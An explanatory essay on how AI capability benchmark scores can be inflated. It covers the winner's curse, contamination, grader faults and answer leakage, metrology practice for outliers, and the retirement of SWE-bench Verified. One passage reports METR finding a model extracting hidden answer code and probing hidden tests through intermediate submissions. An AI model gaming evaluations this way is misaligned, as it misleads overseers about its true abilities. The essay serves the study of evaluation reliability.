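# Checking an unusually high AI capability score before it becomes the reference

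## Why one high score can become the reference for everyone

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair software, break into a computer system or answer chemistry questions. Companies that build models, government institutes and independent research groups all run these tests, and the results inform decisions about release and safety. Most tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the model passed.

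Evaluators (the organisations or teams that run the tests) often get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, averaged 16 runs of its own and got 55%. People who need a single figure commonly favour the higher one, which then becomes the reference score against which they judge every other result for that model and benchmark. There is a respectable argument for doing this, but it holds only if no mistake has inflated the high score.

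### From task to score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects, which a model must resolve by changing the project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and that their judgments ruled out 68.3% of them as unclear, unfairly graded or otherwise faulty. The benchmark is no longer useful for testing the strongest models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, citing contamination and faulty tests in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the testing company Vals AI has archived its *SWE-bench Verified* page with a top score of 97%. But the benchmark is still a useful example of how such a test works, because evaluators have documented it unusually well.

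One of its tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy from before the bug was fixed, but not the tests used to judge its fix.

A language model only produces text, so to let it act, the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a fairly simple setup. The prompt contains the issue, a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and a list of tools, one for running commands and two for editing files. The model reasons briefly and calls a tool, then the scaffold returns the tool's output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and this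 repeats. On the SymPy task, a model might search for `kernS`, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and try the example again. If it uses more than two million tokens of fresh input and output, the scaffold makes it submit its current work.

The harness is the software that runs the tasks, records what happens and passes the results to the grader. Epoch AI runs each task in its own container, a small isolated Linux system, without network access. It also deletes the project's version history from after the issue, because that history contains the human repair.

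The grader then decides whether an attempt passed. A grader can be a program or another language model; here it is two groups of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check how other code behaves. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and pass after it. For the SymPy task, the test checks that `kernS` now returns the right formula for the text that used to crash it. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human repair, and they catch attempts that break something else. An attempt counts only if it passes every test in both groups. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is good. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The score is the share of tasks passed, which Epoch AI computes over 484 tasks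 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

Besides the pass or fail, each attempt leaves a transcript containing the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls and their results, and the grading. Only the transcript can distinguish an agent that understood a bug from one that copied the repair out of the version history, because both can earn the same pass, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

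### Why a failure counts for less than a success

Elicitation means prompting, equipping and configuring a model so that it shows what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists some techniques. An evaluator can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

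The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one. Newer models depend less on the scaffold, but according to Epoch AI, changing it still moves the result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Computing budgets matter too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, larger token budgets raised performance substantially in several domains, and a fixed budget could understate newer models more than older ones.

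An evaluator can learn rather little from a failed task, because some failures have nothing to do with ability. Epoch AI measured 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing among the four options would give 25%, because the model had put its answers in the wrong format. When UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of cybersecurity tasks, it found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. UK AISI could not determine whether the model was able to solve those tasks. Tasks can also be flawed. One task in the original SWE-bench required a warning message whose exact wording did not appear in the issue.

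Bad prompting can stop a capable model from repairing `kernS`, but it is hard to see how it could make an incapable model succeed. One working repair therefore shows that the model can do it, while even a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because someone else's prompt might have worked. This makes low scores easier for critics to dismiss than high ones. When OpenAI published the safety tests of its model o1, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called many of the scores unreasonably poor, blamed a failure of elicitation and declined to take the tests seriously as assessments.

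### The argument for the highest score

The case for trusting the highest score starts by defining a model's ability on a benchmark as the share of tasks it could solve under the best setup anyone could give it.

1. Every pass is genuine: the model solved the task through the ability that the benchmark is there to measure.
2. If a model can solve a task under one evaluator's setup, it can solve it under the best setup.
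3. Therefore no score exceeds the model's ability, and every score is a lower bound on it.
4. A failure sets no upper bound, because a better setup might have turned it into a pass.
5. Among several lower bounds on the same quantity, the highest is the most informative.
6. Therefore the highest score is the best lower bound on ability, and lower scores from other evaluators are no evidence against it.

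Leaving chance aside, the steps follow, and research on elicitation supports the claim about failures well. But a score doesn't show whether the passes are genuine. The score is $s = g + f$, where $g$ is the share of tasks with genuine passes and $f$ is the share with false ones. Although $g$ can never exceed the ability $A$, false passes can raise the score above $A$ by as much as $f$.

Suppose three evaluators report 52%, 55% and 71% for one model. If all the passes are genuine, the model's ability is at least 71%, and the other two evaluators probably tested it badly. If 20 of the 71 points are false passes, the third evaluator has shown only 51%, which is lower than both other scores, and the best lower bound is 55%. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which case is true.

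An upward error is a fault that makes a score higher than the measured ability warrants, and there are four main kinds. Contamination means that benchmark tasks or answers, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model may recall a solution it could not have worked out. A grader can pass work it should fail, for instance because its tests leave out the case that an incorrect fix handles wrongly. In answer leakage, the model gets the answer during the test, through a tool, a file, the internet or the scaffold. Finally, the harness or the later analysis may contain an ordinary mistake, such as a script that drops failed attempts before computing the average.

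### How the reference acts on other evaluators

Once a high score is public, evaluators who get a lower one have to explain the gap, and the easiest explanation is that their own setup is worse. Epoch AI attributed its ten-point shortfall on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to differences in evaluation settings, but noted that evaluators often do not publish the prompt and temperature (a setting for randomness) needed to find the exact cause. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a wider gap. DeepSeek had published a score of 57.6% for its model R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold called Agentless, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own tools. Brand and Denain had seen some models fail to call those tools correctly, which ends in a failed run, so a fault in Epoch AI's setup is quite plausible in this case.

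Evaluators also deliberately use published scores to check that a model is running properly. Many models with downloadable weights are available through several hosting companies, and Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty ones or ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. An evaluator who is unsure about a host can first try to reproduce a known score, which Epoch AI describes as a laborious and costly part of the job. The July 2026 *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare early results with developer-reported scores or other published evaluations.

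Checking new results against a high score is sensible when that score is sound, but it biases the search for faults toward lower results. An evaluator who lands 15 points below the reference looks for faults in the setup and will usually find some, because every setup involves dozens of debatable choices. The evaluator fixes them, runs the test again, and stops looking once the scores agree. An evaluator who matches the reference on the first try has much less reason to look.

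If false passes have inflated the reference score, a later evaluator who tries to match it may fall short, and their more accurate result may be attributed to weak testing. Or they may match it by repeating the error, for example by turning on the web access that let the first evaluator's model find the answers. The agreement would then look like confirmation to an outsider.

Some evaluators don't try to match the highest score. Epoch AI kept its 55% score alongside the 65%. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs all models in the same scaffold, rather than the ones developers build for their own models, to make the comparison fair. A standard scaffold is the right choice for ranking models, but it does little to reduce the influence of a high reference score, because anyone who wants to know the most a model can do will discount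 the result as under-elicited.

### The time horizon

One of the most closely watched scores, METR's time horizon, is a length of time rather than a percentage. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It tries out scaffolds for the model on a small development set and fixes what it calls spurious failures. Then it runs the model six times on each task of a larger test set, around 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. Finally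 it fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, since $p(h) = 1/2$. For GPT-5 the fit gave about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The estimate is rough, and gets rougher as models approach the limits of the task set. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, one of the method's main authors at METR wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

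Near that limit, a score depends heavily on whether the model's successes are genuine. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found the model extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a task, and using intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours on the same data.

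## Why picking the highest score favours errors, and how measurement laboratories handle outliers

The argument for trusting the highest score treats each result as the model's ability minus whatever the evaluator failed to draw out. A fuller account of evaluator $i$'s score has two more terms:

$$s_i = A - u_i + f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $A$ is the ability under the best setup, $u_i$ the shortfall from imperfect elicitation, $f_i$ the share of false passes, and $\varepsilon_i$ luck, which can raise or lower the score. People take the highest of several scores in the hope of finding the evaluator with the smallest $u_i$. This also tends to pick out the evaluator with the largest share of false passes and the best luck, because both raise a score too.

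### Luck

Suppose five evaluators test a model that would pass 70% of a very large pool of tasks. Each draws 200 tasks at random, elicits the model equally well and makes no mistakes. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. A single score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, which is about 3.8 points. A reader who always picks the top score would credit the model with roughly 74%.

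Evaluators usually run the same fixed set of benchmark tasks, so chance differences between their scores come only from variation between runs. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the 200 tasks, never solves another 20%, and solves the rest half the time. Its average is still 70%, but the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the highest of five scores is only about 1.8 points too high. Averaging several runs for each score reduces the excess further.

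The highest score tends to be an overestimate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on AI leaderboards. They redrew tasks at random from a benchmark thousands of times, ranked the entries again each time, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, they estimated the overstatement at 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

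Most of those entries use different models, but three of the top seven run Claude 4.5 Opus in different scaffolds, with scores of 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. Xu and colleagues place all three in a leading group of 13 entries whose order cannot be determined from the 500 tasks. A gap of two or three points between scaffolds may therefore be very weak evidence that one is better.

The winner's curse can also affect a single evaluator, because elicitation often means trying many setups and keeping the best. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 200 tasks, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, the best prompt will look about 3 points better than it is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that reporting the winning setup's score can change the conclusion about whether tuning beat the default prompt. They propose freezing a shortlist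 of setups, then repeatedly splitting a fresh set of tasks into one part for choosing a setup and another for scoring it. METR's practice of trying out scaffolds on a separate development set guards against the same problem.

### Errors

More tasks reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't reduce upward errors. If a tool exposes the answer to one task in ten, the share is the same whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000.

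Suppose that each of ten evaluators has a 5% chance of making a serious upward error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them makes one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

An error that adds 15 points to one evaluator's score will nearly always make that score the highest. So although only one score in twenty is badly wrong, someone who picks the highest of ten will get a badly wrong one about 40% of the time.

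| Number of evaluators | Average excess of the highest score through luck alone | Chance of at least one serious upward error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 10% |
| 5 | 3.8 points | 23% |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 40% |
| 20 | 6.1 points | 64% |

The middle column assumes that each evaluator draws their own 200 tasks. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common serious errors are. Whatever the exact figure, keeping the highest result means that each additional evaluator is another opportunity for an error to become the reference, even though independent repetition normally makes a measurement more trustworthy.

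### How far to believe a 15-point lead

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a score 15 points above the rest is genuine, once the reader has assigned a probability to each possible cause. As an invented example, suppose that before any audit an evaluator has a 4% chance of landing 15 points above the others through better elicitation, a 2% chance through an upward error, and a 0.1% chance through luck. In the other 93.9% of cases there is no such lead. The probability for luck is small because the gap between two scores on separate draws of 200 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, and 15 points is more than three times that.

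Once the lead has appeared, only the three causes remain, and the probability that it comes from better elicitation is

$$\frac{4}{4 + 2 + 0.1} \approx 0.66$$

Now suppose the score passes an audit that catches 80% of upward errors and wrongly fails 5% of sound results. A lucky score counts as sound here, because nothing in the procedure was at fault. Each cause keeps only the share of cases that would pass:

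$$\frac{4 \times 0.95}{4 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{3.8}{4.295} \approx 0.88$$

Had the score failed the same audit, the probability would have dropped to about 11%. The answers move a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Genuine, before the audit | Genuine, after passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 88% |
| Upward errors twice as common (4%) | 49% | 81% |
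| Better elicitation much rarer (1%) | 32% | 66% |
| Both of these changes | 20% | 51% |
| Audit catches only 50% of errors | 66% | 78% |
| Audit catches 95% of errors | 66% | 95% |
| Audit wrongly fails 20% of sound results | 66% | 87% |

For someone reading a score that has passed the audit, the share of errors the audit misses matters much more than the false-alarm rate, which hardly matters except to the evaluators whose sound work fails. In the original example, a pass multiplies the odds of better elicitation over an upward error by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the audit catches only half of the errors, a pass multiplies those odds by 1.9.

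The starting assumption about elicitation deserves as much attention as the audit. A 4% chance may be fair if the other evaluators made only a casual attempt. If several have already worked hard on their scaffolds, another evaluator is less likely to do 15 points better. Newer models also depend less on the scaffold than GPT-4 did, so the same 15-point lead is more suspicious for them. How much confidence is enough depends on the decision being made.

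### How laboratories set a reference value

Chemists and physicists have long had to deal with laboratories whose results disagree with everyone else's. In a proficiency test, a provider sends portions of one material to many laboratories, such as wine to be tested for lead. The provider judges each result against an assigned value, its best estimate of the true concentration. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) lists several ways to obtain this value. The provider can pay a reference laboratory to measure the material, use a material with a certified value, add a known amount of the substance to a clean base, or rely on a group of expert laboratories. Most often it uses the consensus of the participants' results, which costs nothing extra. In every case, it keeps the value secret until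 the deadline for submitting results has passed.

The provider turns a result $x$ into a score

$$z = \frac{x - x_a}{\sigma_p}$$

where $x_a$ is the assigned value and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation that is good enough for the purpose. A score above 3 or below −3 tells the laboratory to look for a cause.

A plain mean makes a poor consensus value because one extreme result pulls it away from the others. The international standard ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) describes the usual assumption that competent laboratories produce roughly symmetrically distributed results, mixed with some erroneous values. Robust averages limit the influence of the erroneous values. The median does this by taking the middle result when they are ranked. The standard's "algorithm A" starts from the median, moves any result more than 1.5 robust standard deviations from the centre to that limit, recalculates the centre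 and spread, and repeats until both settle.

Suppose ten evaluators score one model at 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 73%. The mean is 56.4%, the median is 55% and algorithm A gives about 55.1%. The 73% score has almost no effect on the two robust averages, the median and algorithm A.

National measurement institutes, which maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as length and temperature, use a more formal procedure called a key comparison. One institute acts as the pilot and collects the results. In one comparison, 21 institutes each calibrated a cell holding water at its triple point, the temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist, and sent it to the pilot, which compared all the cells. A key comparison produces a reference value. The International Committee for Weights and Measures, CIPM (2021), regards this value as a close approximation of the true one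 and publishes each institute's deviation from it, with an uncertainty. Its thermometry committee, CCT (2026), notes that participants in nearly all past temperature comparisons were more cautious, and some described the reference value as just a common baseline.

The committees calculate the reference value in different ways. In photometry, the measurement of light, the default is a weighted mean that gives more weight to institutes with smaller stated uncertainties. The photometry committee's guidelines, CCPR (2019), set a cut-off so that no institute gains extra weight by stating an extremely small uncertainty. For thermometry, CCT recommends a weighted mean when the results agree. When they scatter too widely, it recommends a method that allows for unexplained differences between laboratories, and when there are a few outliers, a median or another robust estimate.

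The measurement committees disagree more sharply about whether an outlier should count. For length measurements, *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) keeps outliers in the published report but leaves them out of the reference value. The photometry committee lets participants agree to exclude an obvious outlier, in a discussion that doesn't identify the laboratory that produced it. The thermometry committee (CCT) requires a substantive reason, such as an incorrect calibration or a marked departure from the protocol. Distance from the other results is not sufficient, even if a statistical test labels the result an outlier. The thermometry rule suits AI evaluation best, because an evaluator with unusually good elicitation would also get a score far from the others.

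### Checking a result without knowing which way it is off

Before anyone settles the reference value, the pilot gives a laboratory with an odd result one chance to find a mistake. Lewis and Coveney tell the pilot to ask for a check within four weeks, without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. The check is meant to correct blunders or uncover a problem that could also affect the laboratory's customers. After the pilot has circulated everyone's results, no laboratory can withdraw its own.

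The CIPM's general guide has the same rule. Laboratories with anomalous results check them for numerical errors, again without learning the size or sign of the anomaly, and a result stands if its laboratory finds no such error. The photometry committee's rules are stricter. The pilot laboratory sends each participant data that show whether that participant's measurements agree with one another, after removing anything that shows how they compare with the pilot's. If those data can't reveal the anomaly, the pilot may only send a general warning to all participants, so the laboratory concerned doesn't learn that the warning is about its result.

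The secrecy guards against what Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test*, calls expectation bias. Suppose an organiser sends a discrepant result back for revision, then includes the revised figure in the consensus if it is closer to the others and ignores it if it is further away. Agreement then grows whether or not anyone has found a real mistake. A laboratory that knows its result is 15 points too high can introduce a similar bias by searching only for faults that raise results and stopping when the gap has closed. If it knows only that something looks odd, it has to consider faults in both directions and can't use the gap to decide when to stop. The limit of one attempt matters too, because a second request would reveal that the first correction had not been enough.

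AI evaluators who check their results against a published score have no such protection.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Averaging works badly for AI capability scores. In chemistry, one competent laboratory may measure a little high and another a little low, so their biases largely cancel. Poor elicitation only lowers scores, so if no evaluator makes an upward error, the average understates the model's ability by the evaluators' average shortfall.

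If the one of the ten invented evaluators that scored 73% wrote a much better scaffold and all of its passes are genuine, the robust average understates the model's ability by about 18 points. With a $\sigma_p$ of 3 points, this best evaluator gets a $z$ of about 6, twice the level at which a laboratory should start looking for its mistake. Thompson and colleagues warn that when most results are biased, as in this example, the unbiased participants may unfairly receive extreme scores. They think a bias of the whole group rarely goes unnoticed, except in small groups that all use the same method, and find that participants more often split into several distinct subgroups. They also find that a consensus of fewer than about 15 participants is too uncertain to be very useful, and few AI models have 15 independent evaluators running the same benchmark.

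A consensus works well in one situation, when all the evaluators use the same scaffold, settings and token budget. Differences between their scores can then come only from luck and mistakes, not from better elicitation, so the median is a good reference. With ten evaluators and a 5% error rate, at least five would have to make an upward error at once before an erroneous score could enter the median, which happens about once in 16,000 cases if the errors are independent. But this median measures only what the model does in that scaffold, and another scaffold may produce a higher score.

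Errors are also not always independent. Thompson divides a laboratory's result into the true value, a bias common to all the laboratories, a bias peculiar to that laboratory, and random variation. Averaging many results largely removes the last two but leaves the common bias. CCT also warns that no statistical procedure can detect a shared bias from the results alone. Contamination is a shared bias because it affects every evaluator who runs the benchmark on that model. A lenient grader that everyone downloads with the tasks is another. Neither makes one evaluator's score stand out, so an outlier check is better at finding faults peculiar to one evaluator, such as a leaked answer in a scaffold or a mistake in the analysis.

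The blind check for a technical cause does carry over to AI evaluations, and so does the rule that a result shouldn't be rejected only because it is far from the others. Neither assumes that the true value lies in the middle. If the evaluator who got 73% finds nothing wrong, the score stands, even if no other score is close to it.

However, blinding is harder to arrange when scores are public. An evaluator who gets 73% after others have published scores in the fifties already knows how far above them the result is. Metrologists avoid this by having everyone submit results to the pilot laboratory before seeing anyone else's. The nearest equivalent in AI is a series of three joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise. Even without such an arrangement,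 a reviewer can check the setup and a sample of runs without knowing the total score or what other evaluators got.

The check also has to be more thorough than the one metrologists use, because an AI score that passes it may become the reference itself. In a key comparison, an outlying result that passes the check stays in the report but hardly moves a robust reference value. Looking for numerical errors, as CIPM asks, would miss most of the ways a model can get a false pass. If this check caught 20% of upward errors in the invented example, passing it would raise the probability that the 15-point lead is genuine from 66% to only 69%.

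## Contamination: the model has seen the test in training

An evaluator can check their entire setup and still miss contamination, because it happens earlier, when the developer trains the model. Developers train on trillions of tokens of text and code, much of it collected automatically from the internet, where most benchmarks and their source material are freely available.

### How test material gets into training data

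The simplest form of contamination is a verbatim copy of test questions in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. In the data for the last stage of training, they found exact copies of about half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark the developers use to evaluate the model. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the copies.

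Training data can also contain paraphrases of test problems. The same search found rewordings or close equivalents of all 257 exercises in the Python benchmark MBPP and 77.5% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. These figures are approximate because a language model judged which texts were equivalent. Some matches may be coincidences, since many people write similar programming exercises.

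People also discuss solutions in release notes, forum threads and blog posts. A model can also learn an answer from the code behind a task without seeing the benchmark. For example, a model trained on a recent copy of SymPy has seen the repaired `kernS`. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that keeping the benchmark secret doesn't prevent this. A private set of genetics questions written from published case reports is contaminated from the start.

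### Why one model gains and another does not

Models differ in what they saw in training and in how much of it they retained. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build a whole codebase from a specification, checks for this by measuring the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also appear in the original public project. For three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the share was above half on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. For eight other models, it did not reach half on any task.

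The gain also depends on how good the model already is. If it remembers the answers to a share $r$ of the tasks, and would have solved a share $q$ of those anyway, contamination adds at most

$$f = r(1 - q)$$

to its score. With 20% of the answers in memory, a model that would have solved 30% of those tasks gains up to 14 points, while one that would have solved 90% of them gains no more than 2.

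Even a small amount of contamination can raise a score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by paraphrases of murder mysteries from a benchmark called MuSR. The model scored 66.4% on the mysteries it had seen in paraphrase, compared with 50.0% on the benchmark after training on only the ordinary examples. Both versions scored 28.0% on a different detective benchmark, so the model hadn't improved at detective problems in general. In a related experiment with the ZebraLogic benchmark, however, training on paraphrased puzzles hardly helped, and only exact copies raised the score much.

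### Searching the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for the test. The usual method is to cut each task into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words or tokens and flag the task if any run also appears in the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that such a check flagged 175 of 450 logic questions. The developers had drawn the test and some of the training data from the same pool, and their original script had skipped that pool because they assumed it was only for evaluation. Removing the flagged questions changed the model's score by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version.

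Paraphrases and translations share few exact word sequences with the original, so this search misses them. Spiesberger and colleagues instead turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match for each, and for 77.5% when they checked the closest 100. The method also takes a lot of computation, so they could cover only 1% of the data from the main phase of training.

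Most developers don't publish their training data, so *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead, assuming that a question available online is probably in at least one model's training data. This can identify a benchmark at risk of contamination, but it can't show whether a particular model was trained on it.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

A model can't have trained on tasks written after its cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. An evaluator can therefore compare its scores on tasks from before and after that date. A sharp drop on the newer tasks suggests contamination.

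However, the newer tasks may simply be harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after the model's release, taken from a similar benchmark, SWE-rebench. Those two scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the 30-point gap is due to contamination.

New tasks can also contain old material. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on projects created after the models' reported training cutoffs and found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of the projects. One was a collection of Java teaching projects that closely resembled one that had been on GitHub since 2018. Tasks also stop being new once a model is released with a cutoff later than their creation.

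### Rewriting the tasks

Another approach is to change what the model might recognise without changing the problem. Chen and colleagues did this to SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, shuffled the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. After each of the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

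| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Chen and colleagues tested the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, rewording the bug report alone lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. An evaluator who only rephrases the question may therefore miss most of the effect.

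The disguise might also have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues applied it to the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate stayed at 17.3%. This result is helpful but weak evidence, because the model had solved only 19 of those tasks. If its pass rate had dropped by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference small enough to be masked by random variation.

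Part of the drop has causes other than inflation. On one bug in Django, a web framework, an agent took 37 actions in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, and submitted the same repair both times. A human expert would also slow down if someone renamed everything in Django, and knowing a popular library well is a real skill. The agents had a limit of 250 actions, so some may have failed only because they ran out of actions. The method can also understate inflation, because a model that remembers the idea behind a repair can still use it after the names have changed.

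### Asking the model to recite the test

The most direct evidence comes from asking a model for details it could only know from training. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to get such details from another model. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and for the strongest cases a second check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself.

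OpenAI questioned three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs. Claude reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini gave details of a bug report and its repair when given only the task's ID. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, but Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in which human experts revealed the bug report piece by piece. For every model they tested, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the repair or its tests on more than 18%.

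Details that a model recalls about a test are good evidence of contamination only if they are hard to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models could name the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on tasks outside it. A correct file name is therefore weak evidence, while a comment reproduced verbatim is strong evidence because a model is unlikely to guess the exact wording.

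A model's failure to recite a test item is weak evidence that it didn't see the item in training. The model may refuse or need a different prompt, or it may have learned from a paraphrase and have no exact wording to repeat. Successful recitation doesn't show how many points contamination added to the score, since the model might have solved the task anyway.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

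When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it gave two reasons, the recitation evidence and an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged 59.4% defective. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the bug report never mentioned. In 18.8% they checked for extra features, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 defective tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

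Tests that reject correct work make scores too low, but they also make contamination easier to notice, because a model that meets a requirement missing from the task description has probably seen the answer. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the bug report. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

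The 97% that Vals AI later recorded looks odd given that 82 of the 500 tasks are defective. A model with that score failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the defective ones. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, but many of those passes probably came from answers memorized in training or found during the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of recitation on it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

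### Two accidents in July 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the tasks come from a tool that traces finished code back to the requests Cursor's engineers made to an AI agent. A later copy of Cursor's codebase would therefore contain solutions to many of the tasks.

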